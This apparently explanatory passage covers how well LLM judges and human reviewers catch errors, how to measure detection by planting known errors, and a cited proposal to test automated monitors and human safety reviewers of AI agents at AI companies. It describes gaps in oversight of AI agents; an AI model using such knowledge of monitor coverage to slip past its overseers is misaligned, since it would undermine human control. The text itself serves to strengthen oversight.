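Models that check clinical notes are also worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave eight model-based checkers pairs of notes on the same consultation, one complete and one with an error. The checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and look for each one in the note worked better, but the best version still detected only 36.9% of the faulty notes.

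People may be a useful second check here because they can miss different errors than models do. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in the portal experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But people and models find some of the same items hard. In Cassell and colleagues' review, human reviewers disagreed on 14% of all abstracts and on 21% of those the model got wrong. For full papers, the figures were 13% and 36%.

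### Testing the reviewers

Since detection rates vary so much, a team can't assume that its own reviewers catch 80% of errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies assigned to them. Gan and Gan note that the EU's AI Act requires competent human overseers for high-risk systems but does not specify how to maintain that competence when AI does the routine work.

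Competence can also fade with AI use. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopy at several centers. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centers introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the drop.

A team can measure d by planting known errors among ordinary items and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The rate also helps estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers found 20 real errors, there were probably about 25 in total (20 / 0.8), so about five remain. At three minutes each, the 50 planted items take 2.5 hours to read.

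This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and making it harder required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Gan and Gan point out that such tests measure detection only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the team should also plant them sparingly over a long period and have software remove any that reviewers miss.

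*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests for AI companies, where automated monitors do most of the checking and less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer. The tests would measure the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the people miss, and the time from an agent's action to a human response. According to the paper, no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

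Review also assigns responsibility, which is an objection to judging checkpoints only by their detection rate. Dreamer told O'Connell that whoever signs a report will always own it. A patient or regulator can question a named reviewer, and that reviewer has a reason to refuse approval when an answer looks doubtful. The decision rule leaves out these benefits, which exist even if the reviewer catches few errors.

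The need for accountability doesn't justify having a person read every item, because an organization can make someone responsible for the whole process, including the choice of model and the size of the sample. Holding reviewers responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of finding is also unfair. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight that exists mainly in appearance "fictional" and recommends examining whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to change an outcome. An organization can plant errors to test whether reviewers have enough time and evidence, but it learns whether they have the authority to stop an answer only when they try to stop one.
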